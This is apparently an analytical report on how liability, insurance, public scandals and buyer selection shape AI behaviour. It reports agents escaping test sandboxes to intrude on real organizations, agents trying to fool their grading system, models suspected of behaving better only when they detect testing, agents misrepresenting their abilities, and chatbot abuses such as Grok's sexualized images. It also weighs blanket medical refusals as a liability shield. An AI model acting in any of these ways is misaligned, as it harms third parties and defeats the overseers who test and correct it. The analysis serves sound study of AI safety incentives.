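Two California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. One bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, which is close to what Air Canada argued. The other, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. The operator must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If the operator knows a user is a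 minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed minimum makes small injuries worth suing over. If one user in 1,000 collected the minimum, the cost would be $1 per user, five times the earnings from flattery in the example. But the law doesn't prohibit flattery. Legislators also removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage engagement.

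### What insurers measure

With liability insurance, a company pays a yearly premium instead of facing uncertain future damages. If insurers charge less to cover reliable AI, buyers have a reason to prefer it before anyone has been hurt.

Insurers can also see failures that a single buyer's trial would miss. If an AI reveals a customer's details once in 10,000 conversations, an insurer that pooled 1,000 trials of 300 conversations each would expect to find about 30 leaks.

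But many insurers have started by trying to avoid the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at the time. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

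One reason for this caution is that many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million to an AI error in a given year. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the errors are independent, the actual total will usually fall within a few million dollars of that. If all the companies use one model and its errors affect them all at once, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion. An insurer might therefore charge more to cover companies that use the most popular model, even if it is no less reliable than the others.

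Insurance exclusions affect rich and poor companies differently. A large developer without insurance bears its own losses, so it has more reason to prevent them. A startup with $1 million can pay at most $1 million of a $5 million award, so its expected legal cost is a fifth of the figure in the calculation. Some customers may refuse to buy from an uninsured supplier, which would restore part of the pressure on the startup to make its AI reliable.

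Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy developed by a startup called Armilla. Armilla tests a model first, and the policy can pay if performance later drops, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. A steady 5 percent error rate wouldn't trigger a payment, so such a policy rewards predictability more than accuracy.

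The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, ties insurance to certification under its own standard, AIUC-1. Testers regularly try to make an AI agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. These failures are fairly easy to score and matter to business customers. No comparable policy charges a chatbot's maker more if users trust their own judgment less after a year of use. Certification can also become a proxy that developers train for, much like the flawed safety tests in Eicher's simulation.

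### Harms that courts rarely reach

Liability puts the most pressure on companies to prevent injuries that can be tied to a specific date, victim and transcript. Suppose flattery makes one user in 100 lose $300 a year through slightly worse decisions. The average loss is $3 per user, not much less than the $5 for serious injury in the first example. But hardly anyone would notice the loss or sue over $300. If one in 10,000 of those affected won compensation for their loss, the company would pay an average of 0.03 cents per user.

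Litigation over social media has followed this pattern so far. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held companies liable for harm to minors. But Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health in general. The states suing OpenAI may have more success with diffuse harm, because consumer protection laws generally let a state challenge a false promise without proving each customer's injury. But OpenAI could also respond by promising less, without changing ChatGPT.

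Disclaimers are an easy defense wherever the law allows them. Air Canada also argued that its contract terms ruled out Moffatt's claim, and Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* explains that this argument failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the terms. A company that submitted its terms might have won without making its chatbot any more accurate.

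Refusals can also protect a company from lawsuits. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. A company that feared such suits could make its chatbot refuse every question about medicines. If the chatbot's answers prevented ten injuries for each one they caused, refusing would do more harm than good. It would still reduce the company's legal costs, because people rarely sue over advice a chatbot didn't give.

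Liability has a mixed effect on honesty inside a company. Internal tests that reveal a danger can become evidence that executives knew about it, which gives them a reason not to test. The families suing OpenAI give companies a reason to test by arguing that a lack of reasonable safety testing is itself a fault. Confidential settlements compensate families sooner and spare them a trial, but they also keep much of the evidence from other developers and the public, who might have learned which design choices to avoid.

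### Changes made before any verdict

Supporters of liability can reply that it has already changed products. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat while Garcia's case was pending. Neither company waited for a verdict, as we would expect if lawsuits are costly even for defendants who might win.

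The companies also faced pressure from outside the courts. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots that same September, California was about to pass SB 243, and the press was covering the deaths closely. We can't separate these influences by timing alone, but the kind of change is more informative, because both companies acted first on minors and people in crisis, the groups at the center of the suits. Yet OpenAI set its October 2025 target for daily users while the Raine case was under way. The threat of liability seems to have made some of the most dangerous conversations less likely while leaving return visits as a main measure of success.

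## Public scandals and the withdrawal of misbehaving AI

Negative selection by scandal occurs when a company removes an AI behavior because outsiders notice it and react. These outsiders may be users, journalists, officials or people who have never used the product. Like liability, scandal can protect people who aren't customers, but it works only on faults that someone outside the company can see. It also works much faster than liability. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after launching it in March 2016, because people on Twitter could see it posting racist messages, while the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025 still has no verdict.

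### From occurrence to response

A scandal removes a behavior only if the behavior occurs, somebody recognizes it as a fault, the news spreads, and the company responds by changing the product. For a given behavior:

removals per month = n × d × p × r

Here n is how often the behavior occurs in a month, d is the chance that someone notices a given case, p is the chance that a noticed case gets wide publicity, and r is the chance that the publicity leads the company to remove the behavior.

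Suppose a chatbot insults people 1,000 times a month on a public site. If people notice one insult in ten, one noticed insult in 100 becomes news, and the company removes the behavior after half of those news stories, the removal rate is 0.5 a month and the insults last about two months on average. Another chatbot gives slanted financial advice 100,000 times a month in private conversations, and only one user in 100,000 realizes it. If noticed cases are just as likely to become news and the company is just as likely to respond, the slanted advice lasts 200 months on average, or nearly 17 years, even though it is 100 times as common as the insults.

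Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, shows how a fault can persist when a user reports it but hardly anyone else hears about it. In November 2022, while Microsoft was testing the chatbot in India, a user complained about its behavior on the company's support forum and got more hostility from the chatbot in return. Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely three months later with the persona intact, and restricted it only after newspapers had published its threats and declarations of love.

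### Five chatbot scandals

| Case | Behavior | Time to response | What the company changed | Use or revenue afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Racist and abusive posts | 16 hours after launch | Withdrew the chatbot | None; Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo, that December |
| Bing's Sydney, February 2023 | Threats and declarations of love | Ten days after launch | Shortened conversations and restricted topics | Bing passed 100 million daily users in March |
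| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Historically false pictures of people | About three weeks after launch | Suspended all images of people for six months | Alphabet's shares fell more than 4 percent in a day; Gemini later gained users |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler and insults to Jews | Within a day | Deleted posts and changed the system prompt | Mobile revenue more than doubled that summer |
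| Grok's sexualized images, early 2026 | Undressing real people in photos | About a week for the first limits | Limited the feature on X, but less so in the app | Downloads peaked in January and had fallen nearly 60 percent by April |

People noticed Tay's misbehavior almost immediately. Microsoft had designed it to imitate a 19-year-old American girl and to learn from the people it talked with on Twitter, and pranksters taught it slurs, often just by telling it to repeat them. It posted more than 96,000 messages, or about 100 a minute, all of them public. Tay was also an experiment that earned nothing, so Microsoft lost no revenue by withdrawing it.

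Bing's chatbot was worth far more, because Microsoft hoped to use it to win searches from Google. The company kept the product but limited conversations to five exchanges. It also made the chatbot end the conversation if someone asked about its feelings. Many users called the result useless, and Microsoft gradually raised the limit to 30 exchanges. Until August 2024, an optional setting gave access to the model that had produced Sydney.

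On February 22, 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, including accurate ones, after it had drawn Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, among other mistakes. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It began restoring pictures of people in late August, first for paying users. Bing similarly lost long conversations along with its Sydney persona. Companies in a hurry use the quickest fix available, which can remove useful abilities along with the behavior that caused the outcry.

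Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers people publicly on Musk's social network, X. After Grok published antisemitic posts on July 8, 2025, xAI deleted many of them, briefly stopped Grok from replying in text, and removed an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The company launched a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. On July 14, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

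The revenue figure in the table is an estimate from Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer*. Grok 4 and a new $300-a-month plan probably account for much of the increase, so the growth doesn't show that the scandal helped xAI. But any customers who left over the scandal were too few to stop revenue from rising.

These five cases are a biased sample because they all became famous. Companies may quietly fix many faults after a few complaints, without the public ever hearing about them. Still, the comparison suggests that a company is more likely to withdraw a whole product when the product is worth little to it. The GPT-4o rollback fits this pattern, since OpenAI replaced one version of the model and kept ChatGPT running.

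### Did the image scandal cost Grok users?

At the end of December 2025, people began using a new Grok feature that alters photos to undress women and children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by January 3, many people were complaining and Grok's account on X had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards." The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. According to a document published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the group judged about 65 percent to be sexualized and identified 101 sexualized images of children. It estimated that Grok had made more than three million sexualized images in total, including more than 23,000 of children. The group's definition of "sexualized" included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so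 the images varied in severity.

Most of the people in Grok's sexualized images had not asked for them. Users who wanted the feature had no reason to leave, and the victims had no subscription to cancel, so customer choice could not have ended the practice. Governments around the world applied pressure instead, as *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

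X first limited image generation on its site to paying users and left Grok's own app and website largely unchanged, Sherwood News reported. Later curbs stopped Grok's public account from producing sexualized images. But in February, Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reported that the chatbot still made them when asked. The company had therefore moved much of the behavior to where outsiders are less likely to notice it. xAI also shifted some of the blame to its users. In July, while facing lawsuits over the images, it sued a user, according to Masnick and Bode.

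Several firms measured Grok's use during these months, and their figures point in different directions.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US share among the three leading chatbot apps (Apptopia) | 14% in December | 17.8% in January |
| Monthly users of Grok's features (SpaceX filing) | 89 million at the end of 2025 | 117 million on March 31 |
| Downloads (AppMagic) | Over 20 million in January | 8.3 million in April |
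| Daily users on mobile (Similarweb) | 13.9 million in March | 12.2 million in April |

Reuters presents the first row as Grok's share of the American market, but its figures for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 100 percent, so they seem to leave out every other chatbot. Fortune, using the same firm's data, gives Grok 15.2 percent for January. Dividing that by the three chatbots' combined share of 85.7 percent gives almost exactly the Reuters figure, so the two reports agree.

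Grok didn't lose users at the height of the scandal. Its share among the three leaders had grown by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month between January and December 2025, and it grew by 3.8 points in January 2026. Sherwood News reported that the app climbed from 44th place in Apple's App Store on December 26 to fourth, and Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged when the news broke. Millions of people learned from the coverage that Grok would do something other chatbots refused to do, and some of them evidently wanted it.

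Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted by Reuters, thought promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. That explains the long climb through 2025 better than the sudden jump in January, unless X also began promoting Grok more heavily that month. At a staff meeting in February, an xAI executive boasted that Grok had generated six billion images in 30 days, six times as many as Google had recently reported for its own tool.

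Downloads fell later, which Social Media Today links to X's decision to restrict some functions to paying users. By April, Grok had dropped from second to fifth place among chatbot apps by daily users, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). Some people may have left because they disapproved, but others had probably come for the feature and left when it became harder to use. Claude was also gaining users because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The SpaceX figure kept rising through March, perhaps because it counts people who come across Grok's features while using X. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) doesn't break the figure down.

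Data by country could show whether downloads fell because people disapproved or because they lost the feature. If downloads fell just as much where the feature stayed freely available, the cause would be disapproval, fading curiosity or competition. If they fell mainly where X or a government had restricted it, many users had wanted the feature that caused the scandal. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, describes a June report that sexual uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, which gives some support to the second explanation. Sexual uses can include legal fiction and images of people who don't exist, so the figure doesn't measure how much abuse continued.

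Few consumers pay for Grok. In a Recon Analytics survey of 260,000 Americans, 0.174 percent had paid for it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. Grok's maker gained business customers in October, according to Ramp's data, although businesses might be expected to react more strongly than consumers because they have reputations to protect.

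### Agents that attacked real targets during tests

The scandals of summer 2026 involved agents rather than chatbots, and most people learned of them from the organizations responsible. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations, as early as April. Anthropic had told the models that everything they could reach was a simulation.

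A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the discovery and found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the test didn't match the conditions in which customers use these models.

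Anthropic's sales show no sign of damage. The company told investors that its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). That is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. By October 31, its annualized revenue was about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

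This is weak evidence about what customers thought of the incidents, because rapid growth can hide some losses. Most customers couldn't have canceled Mythos 5 anyway. Anthropic offered it only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The damage may also come later. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects agent failures to hurt a company through legal claims, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

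In early September, Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that keeps none of a customer's data but still checks automatically for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The incidents weren't the only possible motive, since Anthropic's data retention terms had already put off some buyers.

The same month, Anthropic reportedly excluded AISI from pre-release testing of its new model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that this had not happened before. The decision may be unrelated to the July incident. But if a company gives testers less access after they embarrass it, the scandal makes later faults harder to detect.

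Harsh punishment for disclosed incidents could also discourage companies from looking for faults, just as liability can. The organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could have avoided the bad publicity by not searching its records.

### The bias toward hidden faults

Suppose 100 AI products have a fault that anyone can see in a screenshot, and another 100 have a fault that shows up only in careful statistics. Each quarter, scandals lead companies to withdraw 30 percent of the remaining products with the visible fault and 2 percent of those with the hidden one. After four quarters:

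products with the visible fault = 100 × 0.70⁴ ≈ 24

products with the hidden fault = 100 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 92

hidden share = 92 / (24 + 92) ≈ 79%

Scandals have helped here by reducing the number of faulty products from 200 to 116. But the share of faults that are hidden has risen from half to 79 percent, even though no company tried to hide anything. Buyers can learn a good deal about a product's visible faults from a year without a scandal, but almost nothing about its hidden ones.

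The bias grows if companies respond to a scandal by concealing a behavior instead of removing it. If, in the example, a third of the 76 products withdrawn for a visible fault come back with the same fault in a form that outsiders can't see, the hidden group gains about 25 products and its share rises to 83 percent, ignoring any that companies withdraw a second time. This happened for a while with Grok's image feature, when X had curbed the public account but the private chatbot still produced the pictures.

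Some forms of sycophancy are easier to expose than others. One screenshot was enough to show ChatGPT praising the idea of a "soggy cereal cafe", and OpenAI withdrew that version within days. A slight rise in how often a model agrees with mistaken users is only visible across many conversations.

### When a scandal leads to better tests

A scandal can also show people where to look for hidden faults, whereas the example assumes that these faults stay equally hard to find. Anthropic searched its test records because of OpenAI's disclosure. It began on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. iTnews reports that AISI likewise searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behavior. OpenAI began testing for sycophancy before releases because of the public reaction to GPT-4o.

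AI also makes such searches much easier. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes a broader scan in which software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. No team of people could have read that many transcripts in a few months. However, Claude may miss faults that it shares with the models it is checking, and METR is investigating as an outside reviewer.

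Suppose that halfway through the year in the example, a scandal leads to a better test that raises the withdrawal rate for hidden faults from 2 to 20 percent a quarter. At the end of the year, about 61 products with the hidden fault would remain instead of 92, and 85 faulty products in total instead of 116. Products with the hidden fault would still make up 72 percent of that total. Their share would stop growing only if the test caught them as fast as the public catches visible faults. Scandals can therefore reduce hidden faults considerably, as the objection says, but visible faults are still removed faster.

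New tests also tend to look for the same kind of behavior as the scandal that inspired them. Anthropic's scan looked for web addresses and other signs of internet access, which is a sensible way to find more cases like OpenAI's but would miss nearly everything else. Some harms don't appear in transcripts. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, had to ask people about their social satisfaction to find that it was lower.

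A model may also behave better in a new test without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after the July incident, and newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or are just more aware of being tested. If they are just more aware, selecting models with the new tests would favor those that misbehave only when they detect no test, which is a version of the problem in Eicher's simulation. Comparing how often agents overstep during ordinary work and in tests would help settle the disagreement.

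## Whether buyers are breeding AI to be friendly

Dogs are mostly gentle because people have long chosen which ones breed, and people also choose which AI systems to copy. A company that withdraws a chatbot after a scandal and keeps one that customers like is acting roughly like a breeder who doesn't let vicious dogs reproduce. Several writers have concluded from this comparison that AI will become tamer.

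### The domestication argument

Boudry made this argument with another philosopher, Simon Friederich, in the academic version of *The Selfish Machine*. They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition favors selfish, power-seeking AI. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that these conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

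1. People control which AI systems get copied.
2. People want useful, obedient systems and reject aggressive or deceitful ones.
3. A trait becomes rarer if it makes people less willing to copy the systems that have it.
4. Therefore, AI should come to resemble dogs more than wild animals.

The first premise matches the usual biological test of domestication, which is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most choose their own mates. AI passes easily, since GPT-5 came from its developers' work and not from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. But people can control which systems get copied without controlling which ones appear. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people can decide whether to run the programs an AI designs, but not which programs it proposes. As AI does more of the design work, developers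 will increasingly be choosing among systems they did not plan.

Boudry supports the second premise in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* by writing that companies hurry to fix chatbots that encourage suicide or urge people to leave their spouses. Microsoft restricted Sydney, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, but only after newspapers or bereaved families had made the behavior public.

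Boudry and Friederich also compare AI with aviation, which became much safer under competition because passengers cared about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison works best for AI failures that, like a plane crash, everyone hears about and can trace to one company. Passengers would have been much slower to leave an airline whose cabin air shortened frequent flyers' lives by a few months.

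The philosophers Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than an airplane, but reply that breeders also worked for centuries without knowing any genetics. Sometimes this went wrong, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties. Boudry and Friederich are right that such ignorance doesn't make a potato selfish, but a poisonous potato is still bad for the people who grew it. An AI could likewise harm its users without being selfish.

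They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with AI.

### Cowen on consumers and armies

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. He begins with a preference that can spread even though it harms the person who holds it. A woman who prefers unfaithful men may suffer for it, but her sons may take after their father and have many children, so the preference survives. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI. A customer who likes a model pays for it, the revenue helps its maker produce more of the same, and the customer buys the next version if they liked the last one. He expects this to favor usefulness and sycophancy, and calls the pressures on AI "relatively benign."

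The contrast may be less sharp than Cowen thinks, because some AI products have something in common with the unfaithful men. The friend-like chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, with no discernible benefit to them.

Cowen worries most about military buyers, who he thinks value obedience to an extreme degree. He thinks the danger comes from evil or badly mistaken people giving the orders, not from the models, and suggests that a larger consumer market might be a benevolent counterweight. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits his description of what armed forces want. It also casts some doubt on whether consumers can be that counterweight, because many of them sided with Anthropic and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers anyway.

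The question of whom a tame AI serves also arises outside the military. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes domesticated AI as serving humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine." A chatbot that discourages a water company's customers from claiming refunds is tame in this sense because it does what its owner wants.

### The exchange in PNAS

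In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took a more pessimistic view in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, fits the ecosystem scenario, and parasites evolved in it. Boudry agrees that releasing AI into such conditions would be dangerous, but he and the three scientists disagree about how close AI is to those conditions and how much safety breeding provides.

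One objection is that AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape control. Animal breeders have instead selected for traits that don't affect people's ability to control the animals, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Buyers of AI agents reward finished tasks, and an agent that is good at getting around technical obstacles may also get around safeguards.

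Müller and his coauthors also object that many different parties select AI. A company may select for docility, while a platform that uses its model may select for engagement. Boudry answered that this is still breeding, since thousands of farmers and dog owners with different aims produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds. He accepted that AI selected for engagement could harm people, as cigarettes do, but blamed the pursuit of profit rather than blind evolution. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI will become selfish, but it gives buyers little reassurance, because such AI could harm them just as much whichever of the two produced it.

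Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, and the reply appeared on July 2. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) repeat that people will have to judge complex AI by its "phenotype," or outward behavior, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. They add that the trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse. Later that month, Boudry conceded that developers will probably see only outward behavior, but noted that dog breeders saw nothing else for thousands of years.

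This is a bigger problem for AI than for dogs because there are so many copies of a model. Developers who ran a million test conversations would probably miss a disastrous fault that appears once in 10 million, yet a model that has 100 million conversations a day would show it about ten times a day. A breeder who missed an equally rare fault in a few thousand dogs would probably never see it do any harm.

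The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception should make a model less likely to last. He and Friederich add that the objection that an AI could hide selfish aims from its breeders is circular, because an AI would do this only if it already had selfish aims. But retraining removes only deception that someone detects, and misleading behavior can spread without a selfish motive, as it did in Eicher's simulation.

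Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Those agents rewrote their own instructions, so this wasn't selection among products. But the experiment shows that buyers who rely on a seller's description can reward a false one.

Both sides support strict limits on self-replicating AI, and Boudry would ban its release. In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking whether a system can copy itself, pass on changes, generate variants and act on the outside world, and what pressures select among the variants, including engagement and market performance. A product can therefore be under strong market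 pressure while people still control every copy, as is the case for most AI products today.

### Docile, pleasing and beneficial

Boudry says companies, regulators and consumers are pressing for obedient, helpful and cooperative AI, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic." He sees sycophancy as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that domesticated AI is good for them.

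Suppose a breeder always keeps puppies from the dogs that greet her most warmly. After enough generations, she will have very affectionate dogs. They may be no better than their ancestors at waking her when the house is on fire, and they could be worse if the dogs that bark at smoke are also aloof at the door. She has selected for dogs that please her, and whether they also benefit her depends on which other traits go along with a warm greeting.

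"Friendly" can refer to three qualities in an AI. A docile AI follows instructions and accepts correction. A pleasing AI is enjoyable to use. A beneficial AI serves the user's long-term interests. If a man asks for a letter cutting off his brother over an unpaid loan, a docile assistant writes it. A pleasing one also tells him he is right. A beneficial one might ask whether he wants to end the relationship or get his money back, and then write the letter he chooses.

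An AI can have any of these qualities without the others. A companion app that hints that it has more to say whenever the user tries to leave may be pleasing, but it isn't docile. An assistant that secretly held back the man's letter might do him a favor, but it would be neither docile nor honest.

Buyers can detect some of these qualities much more easily than others.

| Quality | What a buyer can observe | How soon | What a buyer usually misses |
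|---|---|---|---|
| Docile | Whether the AI follows instructions and stops when told | Minutes | Behavior in rare or unwatched situations |
| Pleasing | Their own enjoyment | The first conversation | Whether the enjoyment will last |
| Beneficial | How things turned out | Weeks to years | How things would have turned out with another AI |

The last entry in the table is the biggest obstacle. No single user in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues could have noticed that a sycophantic chatbot slightly lowered their satisfaction with other people, because they couldn't compare the same three weeks with and without it. Individual buyers can therefore select well for pleasantness and everyday docility, but they can do little to select for long-term benefit unless the results come quickly, as when a program fails its tests.

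Someone could do the checking on everyone's behalf, but buyers have little incentive to pay for it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models this problem mathematically. In the model, people can make an effort to find out which AI systems help them and support those systems. If everyone shares equally in the benefits, people who skip the effort do better than people who make it, and the checking dies out. A school that spent $50,000 on a year-long comparison of AI tutors would be in a similar position, because other schools could use the results for free. A government or a charity could pay for the comparison instead.

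The paper also finds that for helpfulness to spread, people have to reward the particular AI systems that helped. A system that benefits humanity in general gains no advantage over its rivals if that benefit supports them all equally.

### When good conduct pays one time in five

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much good behavior to expect from AI if people reward it only some of the time. It uses a population of copies of one AI agent, called a "lineage." In each generation, every copy faces the same decision between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to either send a document someone has requested or withhold it.

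Suppose that completing the task turns out to be the right choice in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent. The copies can't tell in advance which kind of generation they are in. Each copy that chooses right leaves m copies, and each copy that chooses wrong leaves none. If a share f of the lineage chooses the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when the task is right and m(1 − f) when the rule is right, so:

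long-run growth rate = log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

A lineage grows fastest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8. Its copies then split 80 to 20, the same ratio as the environment's rewards. Each copy chooses right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it always chose the task.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies over ten generations if m = 2, the task is right in eight generations, and the rule is right in two.

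| Share choosing the task | Chance that a copy chooses right | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 68% | 6,872 |
| 90% | 74% | 4,408 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A lineage that always chooses the task does best until the first generation that rewards the rule, and then it disappears. On average this takes five generations. If 20 percent of a lineage's copies follow the rule, those copies let the lineage survive when the rule is rewarded, so the lineage sometimes behaves well without any copy caring about the rule.

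The result assumes that the odds stay the same from one generation to the next and that nothing the copies do can change them. It also assumes that the lineage is large enough for exactly the intended share to make each choice, and that success is all or nothing. The most important assumption is that the same choice is right for every copy in a generation. If each copy faced its own separate 80–20 chance, the lineage would grow by a factor of m[0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)] every generation, and always choosing the task would be best. If the outcome is common to all copies in half of the generations and separate for each copy in the other half, the best share of copies choosing the task is 88 percent.

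Most customers judge their own copy of an AI, so their verdicts are closer to independent events than to one shared outcome. In that case, the model predicts less good conduct than the 80–20 split. If customers reward good conduct one time in five in situations the AI can't tell apart, the fastest-growing lineage never behaves well in them. It behaves well only in situations where customers reward good conduct more than half the time.

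Scandals, court rulings and new laws are closer to a shared outcome because they can affect every copy at once. But they also affect copies that behaved well, which the model assumes are spared. When OpenAI withdrew HH, people who had received honest answers from it lost access too. Brennan and colleagues find that when a single violation can end a deployment, an absolute prohibition can work better than learning from experience. However, an AI can't unlearn such a prohibition, which is a disadvantage if the rule turns out to be wrong.

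The model's reward frequencies reflect what people reward, which may differ from what is good for them. Suppose good conduct would serve users better in 20 percent of cases, but they notice this in only a quarter of those cases and otherwise reward doing the task. Rewards then split 95 to 5 in favor of the task, and the fastest-growing lineage divides its behavior in the same proportion. A lineage that kept to an 80–20 split would behave better but grow more slowly. After 20 generations, one of which rewarded good conduct, it would be only about 15 percent as large as the 95–5 lineage.

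A test environment that scores only completed tasks is an extreme case of this, because it favors agents that always choose the task. Brennan and colleagues connect this with OpenAI's security tests in the summer of 2026, which placed about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments and gave them a single measure of success. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, and much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the grading system. People controlled how these agents were copied, as the domestication argument requires. Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behavior.

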